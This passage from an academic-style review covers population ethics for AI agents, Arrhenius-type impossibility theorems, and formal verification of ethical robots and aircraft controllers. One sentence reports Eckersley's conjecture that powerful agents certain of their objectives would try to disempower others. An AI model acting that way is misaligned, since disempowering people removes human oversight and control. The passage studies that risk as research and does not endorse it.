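Oesterheld's formula includes every structure instead of separating beings that count from things that do not. He argues that the usual criteria, such as life, consciousness and personhood, are very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of a physical system. The formula relies on meaningless structures having a high posterior only for constant utility functions, which value all outcomes equally. This assumption has some basis, because a being with a goal would choose from the few structures that serve it, while a being without one might choose anything. A random pattern is therefore better evidence of indifference than of a goal.

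But under approximate rationality, a being with a goal has a small probability of choosing almost any pattern, and there are very many patterns. A grid of 100 cells has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> sets of cells, each with a structure at every time step. If a change in the history altered each set's welfare by 10<sup>−20</sup>, the total would change by more than ten billion. The sets also overlap, so a brain and the same brain plus one neighbouring cell count separately. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

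Another problem is that the constant functions affect decisions unless their value is 0, although Oesterheld calls them irrelevant. If the constant in the example were 5, the structure's welfare would be 0.57 + 0.29 × 5, or about 2. A meaningless pattern in the same cells, with all its probability on the constant function, would have a welfare of 5, so the agent would have reason to replace the structure with noise. The designer can fix this by setting every constant function to 0.

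The scale for real goals matters too. If a fulfilled goal is worth 1 and a frustrated one 0, no being can have negative welfare, however badly its life goes. If the values are 0 and −1 instead, no being can have positive welfare, and a world of noise is at least as good as any other. Oesterheld sets aside the earlier problem of comparing utilities between beings, or hopes that treating all structures by the same method makes the result fair.

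Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to reduce the number of things that count as having goals. They compare the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal with the hypothesis that it is a device, which simply turns inputs into outputs. A falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but this does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. With equal priors, the probability that a system is an agent is

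$$\frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

where *M<sub>g</sub>* and *M<sub>d</sub>* are the probabilities of its behaviour under the two hypotheses. If a designer added a device hypothesis with a likelihood of 0.7 to the small case, the probability of agency would be 0.175/0.875 = 0.2, and the structure's welfare would fall from 0.57 to 0.11. A thermostat remains a borderline case because both descriptions of it are about equally simple.

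However, Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether a physical system can be consistently interpreted as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, but leaves open how to pick out candidate systems from a closed universe. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) treats agents as the entities within a larger system that perceive, act and are goal-directed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that mathematicians still have no precise definition of an AI system's goals and beliefs.

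An agent could act strangely even with a correct list of preferences. niplav (2023) considers a being that wants as many copies of itself as possible to exist. An agent that counted the preferences of future beings might fill the universe with such copies, since each copy would add a preference to the total and the other copies would satisfy it. Oesterheld's formula counts every structure that ever exists, so it is open to this objection unless the prior makes such preferences very improbable.

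### Infinite totals

If the world never ends, total welfare may be infinite. Suppose one history adds 1 unit of welfare at every time step and another adds 2. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them does not show which history is better. Oesterheld proposes subtracting the two series term by term. The second history is ahead by 1 at every step, so the agent prefers it.

This does not always work, because the order of the terms can change the result. Suppose one history is better than another by 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on in some places, and worse by 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on in others. If the agent alternates between gains and losses when adding, the sum approaches 0.69 and it prefers the first history. If it adds five losses after each gain, every term still appears exactly once, but the sum approaches −0.11 and it prefers the second. Unlike time steps, the sets of cells in an infinite grid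 have no natural order. Oesterheld allows that some pairs of histories may be incomparable, or approximately equally good.

### Fulfilled preferences and believed fulfilment

Oesterheld's formula can credit someone with welfare for events they never hear about. Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018) therefore offers a version in which happiness consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled:

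$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\,E[u(h) \mid a].$$

The expectation *E*[*u*(*h*) | *a*] is the utility that an observer would infer from the physical state of agent *a*, including its memories. In the paper's example, if Anna cares most about the environment and everything she has read and seen suggests it is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy, even if the environment is recovering. In the small case, a structure whose memories made the first goal only 10% likely to be fulfilled would have a hedonic welfare of 0.06 instead of 0.57.

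Oesterheld doubts that the formula captures what people believe. Someone's brain may contain information they cannot use, and people draw bad inferences from what they do know. In his example, Bob knows the accident statistics but considers himself a better driver than average. He feels safer than his evidence warrants, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although news of a lottery win probably makes people happier than having known for years that they are rich.

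### When the number of people varies

Suppose a designer has solved all these problems and can measure everyone's welfare on one scale. The agent must still compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 how hard this is with what he called the mere addition paradox:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
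| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10 and 10 people at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 160 | 8 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and more equality. It follows that B is better than A. Repeating these steps leads to ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, until 10,100 people, each with welfare 0.01 and a total of 101, count as better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. To avoid it, many people want to say A is better than B, but this contradicts the first two judgements.

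A utilitarian agent that maximises total welfare denies that A is better than B. An agent that maximises average welfare denies that A+ is at least as good as A, so it objects to adding people with good lives. Oesterheld's formula adds up the welfare of every structure that ever exists, so it leads to the repugnant conclusion whenever lives barely worth living have a small positive score.

### The paradox in a proof assistant

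*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes the paradox in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. It uses a logic in which ψ is obligatory given φ if ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. "B is better than A+" then means that, given a choice between B and A+, B is permitted and A+ is forbidden.

The program searched for contradictions and for models in which all three judgements are true. Parent and Benzmüller varied the properties of the ranking of worlds and the definition of "best". A best world can be defined as one that is at least as good as every alternative, or as one that has no better alternative. These definitions differ when some worlds are incomparable.

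| Assumption about the ranking | "Best" means at least as good as all | "Best" means none is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next | Inconsistent | Inconsistent in finite models |
| Interval order: very small differences may go unnoticed | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitivity: only "better than" has to carry over | Consistent | Inconsistent in finite models |
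| Acyclicity: no circle of worlds, each better than the next | Consistent | Consistent |

Transitivity therefore creates the conflict, but a designer can weaken it rather than abandon it. Parent and Benzmüller present quasi-transitivity and acyclicity as weaker conditions that most philosophers have overlooked. They write that both work whichever meaning of "best" one chooses, but in their results for finite models, quasi-transitivity works under only one meaning.

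Quasi-transitivity also helps less than the table suggests. The consistent model relies on the logic treating a population as a statement that can be true in several worlds. If each population is instead a single outcome, A is better than B and B is better than A+, so quasi-transitivity makes A better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is at least as good as A.

Acyclicity works for single outcomes, because A+ can be exactly as good as A. But the agent may then cycle through these outcomes, moving from A to A+ at no loss, improving by moving to B, and improving again by moving back to A.

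The remaining option is to keep transitivity, use the second meaning of "best" and allow infinitely many worlds. Parent and Benzmüller prove that the model must then contain an endless series of better and better worlds in which B is true. They consider this solution questionable because, under this meaning of "best", such a series can make everything obligatory.

### An impossibility theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that generalise the paradox. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates the simplest, which has four conditions:

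- **Quality:** some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any high-welfare group, there is a larger low-welfare group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both had the same welfare, at any given level between the two.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is equal and all its members are better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
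- **Dominance addition:** adding lives with positive welfare while making everyone else better off does not make a population worse.

To see the conflict, let P be the population that the quality condition guarantees, say 1,000 people at welfare level 100. In Q, the same people are at 101, and a large number of others are at 1. By dominance addition, Q is not worse than P. R has as many people as Q, all at 2. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that R is at least as good as Q. S has the same number of people at 3, so it is better than R. S is therefore better than P. But if 3 counts as very low welfare, the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S.

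This proof assumes that if Q is not worse than P, it is at least as good, which is false if the two are incomparable. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves a theorem that allows for incomparable populations. It also replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition that is harder to reject. Roughly, adding some number of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living. An agent that maximises total welfare violates this condition. For example, it would add 10 people at −100 and 300,000 people at 0.01, a total of 2,000, rather than 10 people at 100, a total of 1,000.

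In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas found a problem with this theorem. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley explains that one of its conditions was printed with two quantifiers in the wrong order. The number of terrible lives must be the same for every existing population, rather than chosen separately for each. The corrected condition is slightly stronger but still plausible.

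### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

A utility function ranks all outcomes from best to worst, so it must violate at least one condition in each theorem. Eckersley concludes that AI systems should not use utility functions for high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating doctors' time. Learning the function from human feedback does not help, because the result is still a complete ranking. He proposes two ways to build uncertainty into the agent's objective and proves how much uncertainty each requires.

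The first is a partial order, which leaves some comparisons undecided. At least two must be undecided, because if the agent accepts that Q is at least as good as P, R at least as good as Q, and S better than R, transitivity implies that S is better than P. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem covers partial orders, so such an agent still cannot meet every condition. Eckersley argues that it leaves the question open instead of ranking the outcomes the wrong way round.

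The second is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. If a theorem produces a circle of *n* comparisons, every ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a 1/*n* or greater probability of being violated. This minimum is 1/3 for the mere addition paradox and 1/4 for the four-condition theorem.

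An agent that is uncertain how to value populations still needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three views: maximising total welfare, maximising average welfare, and judging a population by its best-off members. Each of Parfit's three judgements is true on two of these views, and so has a probability of 2/3. An agent that always followed the more probable judgement would accept a move from A to A+, then to B, then back to A. If it instead weighted each view's score by the view's probability and added the results, it would again have a single utility function.

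Eckersley suggests that the agent could act only when one option is more likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. He admits that none of the available strategies is ideal. A supervisor can take responsibility for the decision, but no consistent ranking by the supervisor can satisfy all the conditions either.

He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. If true, this would be a strong reason to build in uncertainty even without the theorems.

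### Replies to the theorems

No alternative to a utility function meets every condition in the theorems, so a utility function cannot be faulted merely for failing to meet them all. If the conditions contradict one another, at least one is false, and violating only that one is not a mistake. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the intuition against the repugnant conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. If so, an agent that maximises total welfare would be right to prefer the larger population. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so much about which condition to give up.

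Knutsson also disputes the claim that no theory of population ethics is satisfactory, but for a different reason. He rejects the assumption that one person's positive welfare can make up for another's suffering. An agent built on his view would never accept the terrible lives in the earlier example in return for 300,000 lives barely worth living, or even for any number of excellent lives.

Thornley examines the hidden assumption that a finite number of slight steps can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. To show why someone might doubt it, he describes a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster with mild pleasures. Each extra day improves the oyster's life a little, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. An agent could therefore compare populations first by their total of higher goods, such as love and autonomy,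 and use lower goods, such as sensual pleasure, only to break ties. Thornley shows that this theory meets all five conditions of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem.

The escape fails once outcomes are uncertain. Thornley replaces the conditions about small losses with conditions about small risks, such as the condition that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh a slightly higher risk of a loss to one person. The contradiction then returns even without the assumption about slight steps. The theory that puts higher goods first violates these new conditions because, like a strict value order, it would not accept a one-in-a-billion risk to one person's autonomy, no matter how much pleasure everyone else gained. Since real actions nearly always have uncertain results, an agent would face this version of the problem.

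The theorems may not matter for every practical decision. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, argue that unresolved theory does not imply serious ignorance about which climate policies to pursue. An agent can also avoid the problem if it only chooses between two treatments for the same patients and does not affect who lives or is born. Eckersley replies to this kind of argument that the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support systems, where many small decisions can add up to a result that nobody would have chosen.

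## Checking a specification by machine

A designer who has settled whose welfare counts and how to measure it can still get the wrong behaviour in two ways. The program may fail to follow its ethical theory, or it may follow the theory exactly while the theory and its numbers don't match what people meant. Dennis and Fisher divide the properties that a computer can check the same way. Some concern the implementation, such as whether the program always picks the option that its theory ranks as least bad. Others concern the choice of rules, which researchers test on scenarios where they have already identified the right action. Software engineers call checking the first kind verification and checking the second kind validation.

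Much of this work uses model checking, an automatic search through every behaviour of a model to see whether a formula holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used it to find a motorway controller's obligations.

### A robot governor that follows Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor, a separate program that assesses a robot's possible tasks before the robot acts. They used Asimov's three laws as a test code of ethics because the laws are simple and well known. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

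In the experiments, one small humanoid robot played a human who didn't know which places were dangerous, and a second robot carried the governor. About once a second, the governor simulates the result of each task. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the human's path. The governor then compares the tasks two at a time, first on the danger to the human, then on whether the robot reaches the place it was ordered to go, then on the danger to the robot. If both tasks are good enough on one measure, it compares them on the next. Walking distance or waiting time breaks any remaining tie. In the trials, the robot walked towards a dangerous object when ordered to, but it put off the order when it first had to stop the human from going there.

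An earlier version gave each task a single score, as a utilitarian agent would. Bremner and colleagues replaced the scores with comparisons, partly because arbitrary numbers can make a model checker's search infinite. The checker gives the governor every possible set of comparison results, without simulating any movement, and examines which task the governor picks. With two tasks, each of the three main comparisons has three possible results (the first is better, the second is better, or they tie). The tie-break has two results, and the human is either close to danger or not, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 relevant cases. The checker confirmed, for example, that the governor picks the task that is more dangerous for the robot only if the other task is worse for the human or for obeying the order. Each law took less than a minute to check.

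Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³ × 2 = 314,928 cases. The researchers stopped this check after a week. Many cases are impossible, such as those in which the first task is safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first. In such a circle no task beats all the others, so the governor picks nothing. The checker therefore quickly refuted the claim that the governor always picks a task. Once the researchers excluded circles, that claim passed in about three days, and the checks of the three laws took 64 to 76 hours.

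In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that real distances and times cannot form cycles. Their argument also assumes that no two tasks have the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on everything, including the tie-break, neither would beat the other, so the governor would pick neither, even if both would save the human.

The proofs also don't cover everything the robot does. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the governor compared five: those three and the two original tasks. The proofs take the simulation's predictions as given, so they show that the robot acts for the right reasons, but it could still do the wrong thing if a prediction is wrong. Nor do they cover the thresholds for "good enough". The checker receives only the results of the comparisons, so the proofs would be the same whether the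 robot considered a human safe at 1.5 metres from the danger or at one centimetre.

Even the formulas need checking, because the paper defines its symbol for comparing tasks in two opposite ways, and neither definition makes all three printed formulas match the laws described in the text.

### Ranked principles for an aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues programmed an agent to control an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, the agent follows plans that obey the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan or its plans have failed, it requests new ones from a planner, which labels each plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

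An ethical policy ranks these principles by how bad it is to violate them. In general, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. For each phase of flight, the designers replace these with more specific principles. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares the next rank down. The researchers tried three scenarios. The numbers in brackets are the ranks of the principles each plan might violate, and higher is worse.

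| Scenario | Available plans | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left into the runway lights (1, 2); turn right towards a worker (1, 3); go straight on towards a crewed aircraft (4) | Turn left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Turn left (2); return to base (4); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4) | Turn left, then return to base if that fails |
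| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Land on an empty road (2, 4); in a field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); in a field with people (2, 5) | Land on the road |

Like a value order, the policy does not account for degree, so if two plans were otherwise alike, the agent would be indifferent between a field with one person in it and a field with fifty.

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on the second scenario, letting the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point. For each of the four principles, they proved that if the chosen plan violates it, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates a principle at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. These four properties do not quite establish that the agent picks the best plan. An agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans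 risk a collision with an aircraft. The researchers say that further properties of the same kind can rule this out.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". This qualification matters because an agent whose sensors miss the people in a field may land there and still satisfy every property.

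Dennis and Fisher describe a check of the second class on the same kind of agent. The aircraft must make an emergency landing in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people. The researchers first decided which site was right in each situation. The checker then went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

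The brake scenario shows why a designer needs both kinds of check. The text of the earlier paper gives the worst rank, 4, to hitting the crewed aircraft. The printed program reverses the ranks, giving 1 to hitting the crewed aircraft and 4 to damaging the agent's own aircraft. An agent that applied the paper's rule to the printed ranks would drive straight at the crewed aircraft. It could pass every check of the first class because it would be following its policy correctly, but a single test of the scenario would expose the mistake.

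### Whether approval is enough

Some people think that explicit values make this second kind of check unnecessary. If the designer writes down the values and their order, the people affected can read and approve them, and the system is then "correct by construction" because it is built from premises they have accepted. This view is attractive in ethics because dilemmas often have no agreed answer to test a program against.

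Dennis and Fisher reject this view because people can accept premises without foreseeing what follows from them. Their smart home would not evacuate its residents from a fire. Its model looked straightforward, and the developers had missed the problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of a theory. Stakeholders who approve "double effect" or "maximise welfare" by name may be thinking of a different version from the one in the program.

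A defender could reply that designers should question stakeholders more thoroughly. Dennis and Fisher answer that this is not always possible, since a system may learn its users' values after they have started using it. Designers could also ask stakeholders to approve verdicts as well as premises. For the smart home, stakeholders could require that the house always attempt an evacuation in a fire, regardless of the time of day or any other circumstance. A model checker can search for exceptions, and a resident can see that an exception is a mistake without understanding double effect.

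This approach works best where the right verdict is clear, and even then it may not determine the numbers the agent should assign to outcomes. Suppose stakeholders test a utilitarian agent by asking whether it would save a person or a lamp. It passes if a death counts as −1,000,000 and a broken lamp as −1, but it also passes if the death counts as only −2, in which case it would let someone die to save three lamps.

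### Testing a theory with general provers

Rules that each look reasonable can also contradict one another. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for finding such faults without writing a new prover for every logic of obligation. The designer translates the chosen logic into higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties as well as things and already has good provers. The work has three layers: the logic, a legal or moral theory written in it, and applications of that theory. If the theory has absurd consequences, the designer can change the logic as well as the theory.

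The translation turns each statement into a property that a possible world has or lacks. In Åqvist's system E, one of the logics they translate, "ψ is obligatory given φ" becomes

$$\forall w\,\big[\big(\varphi(w) \wedge \forall v\,(\varphi(v) \rightarrow w \succeq v)\big) \rightarrow \psi(w)\big],$$

where *w* ⪰ *v* means that world *w* is at least as good as world *v*. This is the best-worlds definition of obligation from the population paradox, with "best" meaning at least as good as every alternative. The whole translation takes about 30 lines in the same proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The researchers proved on paper that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to carry out such proofs inside Isabelle itself.

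Their main example concerns European data protection law. It has four statements:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. It ought to keep data that it has processed lawfully, because of an agreement with the customer.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These statements are compatible in ordinary language, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation. The second and fourth statements imply that the company ought to erase Peter's data. The first and third imply that it ought to keep them, because it ought to process them lawfully and, if it does, ought to keep them. The logic does not allow both obligations. A prover found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the provers also derived an obligation to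 kill someone called Mary.

System E avoids this result. Suppose a world is worth 3 if the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, 2 if it processes them unlawfully and erases them, and less otherwise. The best worlds are then lawful, and the best unlawful worlds are those where the company erases the data. When Benzmüller and colleagues entered the rules in this form, a model finder constructed a situation in which all four statements are true, and another in which nobody has an obligation to kill Mary.

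However, the company gets the answer the law intends only if it asks what it ought to do given that it has processed Peter's data unlawfully. If it asks what it ought to do with his data in general, system E implies that it ought to keep the data, because it would do so in the best worlds overall.

David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the same method to check a moral argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. They formalised the argument in Isabelle. With the provers, they found and fixed some minor faults, then confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. The formal version is therefore valid, but a critic can still reject a premise.

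No program can settle every question in higher-order logic, so if a prover runs out of time, the designer cannot conclude that a theory is consistent. A model that satisfies all the rules does prove consistency, but Isabelle's model finders look only for finite models. They were no help to one student who translated a stit logic with time, related to Horty's, because that logic requires infinite models. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) nevertheless describes a translation of a temporal deontic stit logic, intended for obligations that fall on particular agents. It also reports that standard deontic logic was adequate for the Act's article on prohibited AI systems. Standard deontic logic runs into problems when a law also specifies what to do after someone has broken it.

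### Values that change while the system runs

A proof about one set of values may no longer apply after those values change. Autili, Memon and colleagues argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) that designers should expect such changes. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must balance data quality against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the place and the mood of the community.

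They separate hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety rules, from soft ethics, the choices those limits leave open. The drone would always obey airspace regulations, but it would negotiate other trade-offs with people while it operates. Designers would therefore write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and updates itself. A checker might then prove in advance that no update can make the drone break the airspace rules, but it could not prove how close the drone will fly to a nesting site.

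Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a finished system. Negotiation is also poorly suited to utilitarian goals, because people with more bargaining power may get more of what they want and the birds cannot negotiate. A utilitarian designer would let people's answers change the drone's estimates of their welfare, but not the weight it gives each person.

Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns values should store them in symbolic form, retest them on standard scenarios after each change, and report any that conflict with standard ethics. A short list of scenarios would be quick to run, but repeating an exhaustive search might be slow, since the governor's three-task checks took days. Bremner and colleagues also describe a monitor that detects when the world violates the assumptions behind a proof, so that the system can react.

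### Rules that non-programmers can write

Lawyers and ethicists often know what a system should do but cannot write it in logic. Researchers have therefore developed a restricted language, close to English, for writing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for writing and debugging these rules, built from components that had proved usable in nine case studies. The researchers tested the tool's improved interface with only four people.

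*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) checks the rules for an assistive robot in two ways. The first check looks for problems between pairs of rules, including timing problems, and the second examines the whole set. The second is necessary because rules can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. For example, a robot can obey any two of the rules "wait in the kitchen or the hall", "stay out of the kitchen" and "stay out of the hall", but not all three.

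When a check fails, the model checker produces a counterexample that non-specialists find hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses language models to explain these counterexamples in plain language. The model checker still determines whether the rules conflict, so a bad explanation cannot make inconsistent rules pass. But it could lead someone to change the wrong rule, and the new set might be consistent but still wrong.

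Formal tools can also check a language model's own reasoning. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) treats the choice of logic for these checks as adjustable, and the data protection example shows how much can depend on that choice. If a language model also translated people's wishes into formal rules, a consistency check would catch contradictions but could miss a mistranslation. For example, "call for help if the resident falls" could become "call for help only if the resident falls". The new rule is consistent, but it would forbid the robot to call for help if the resident had a heart attack in bed.
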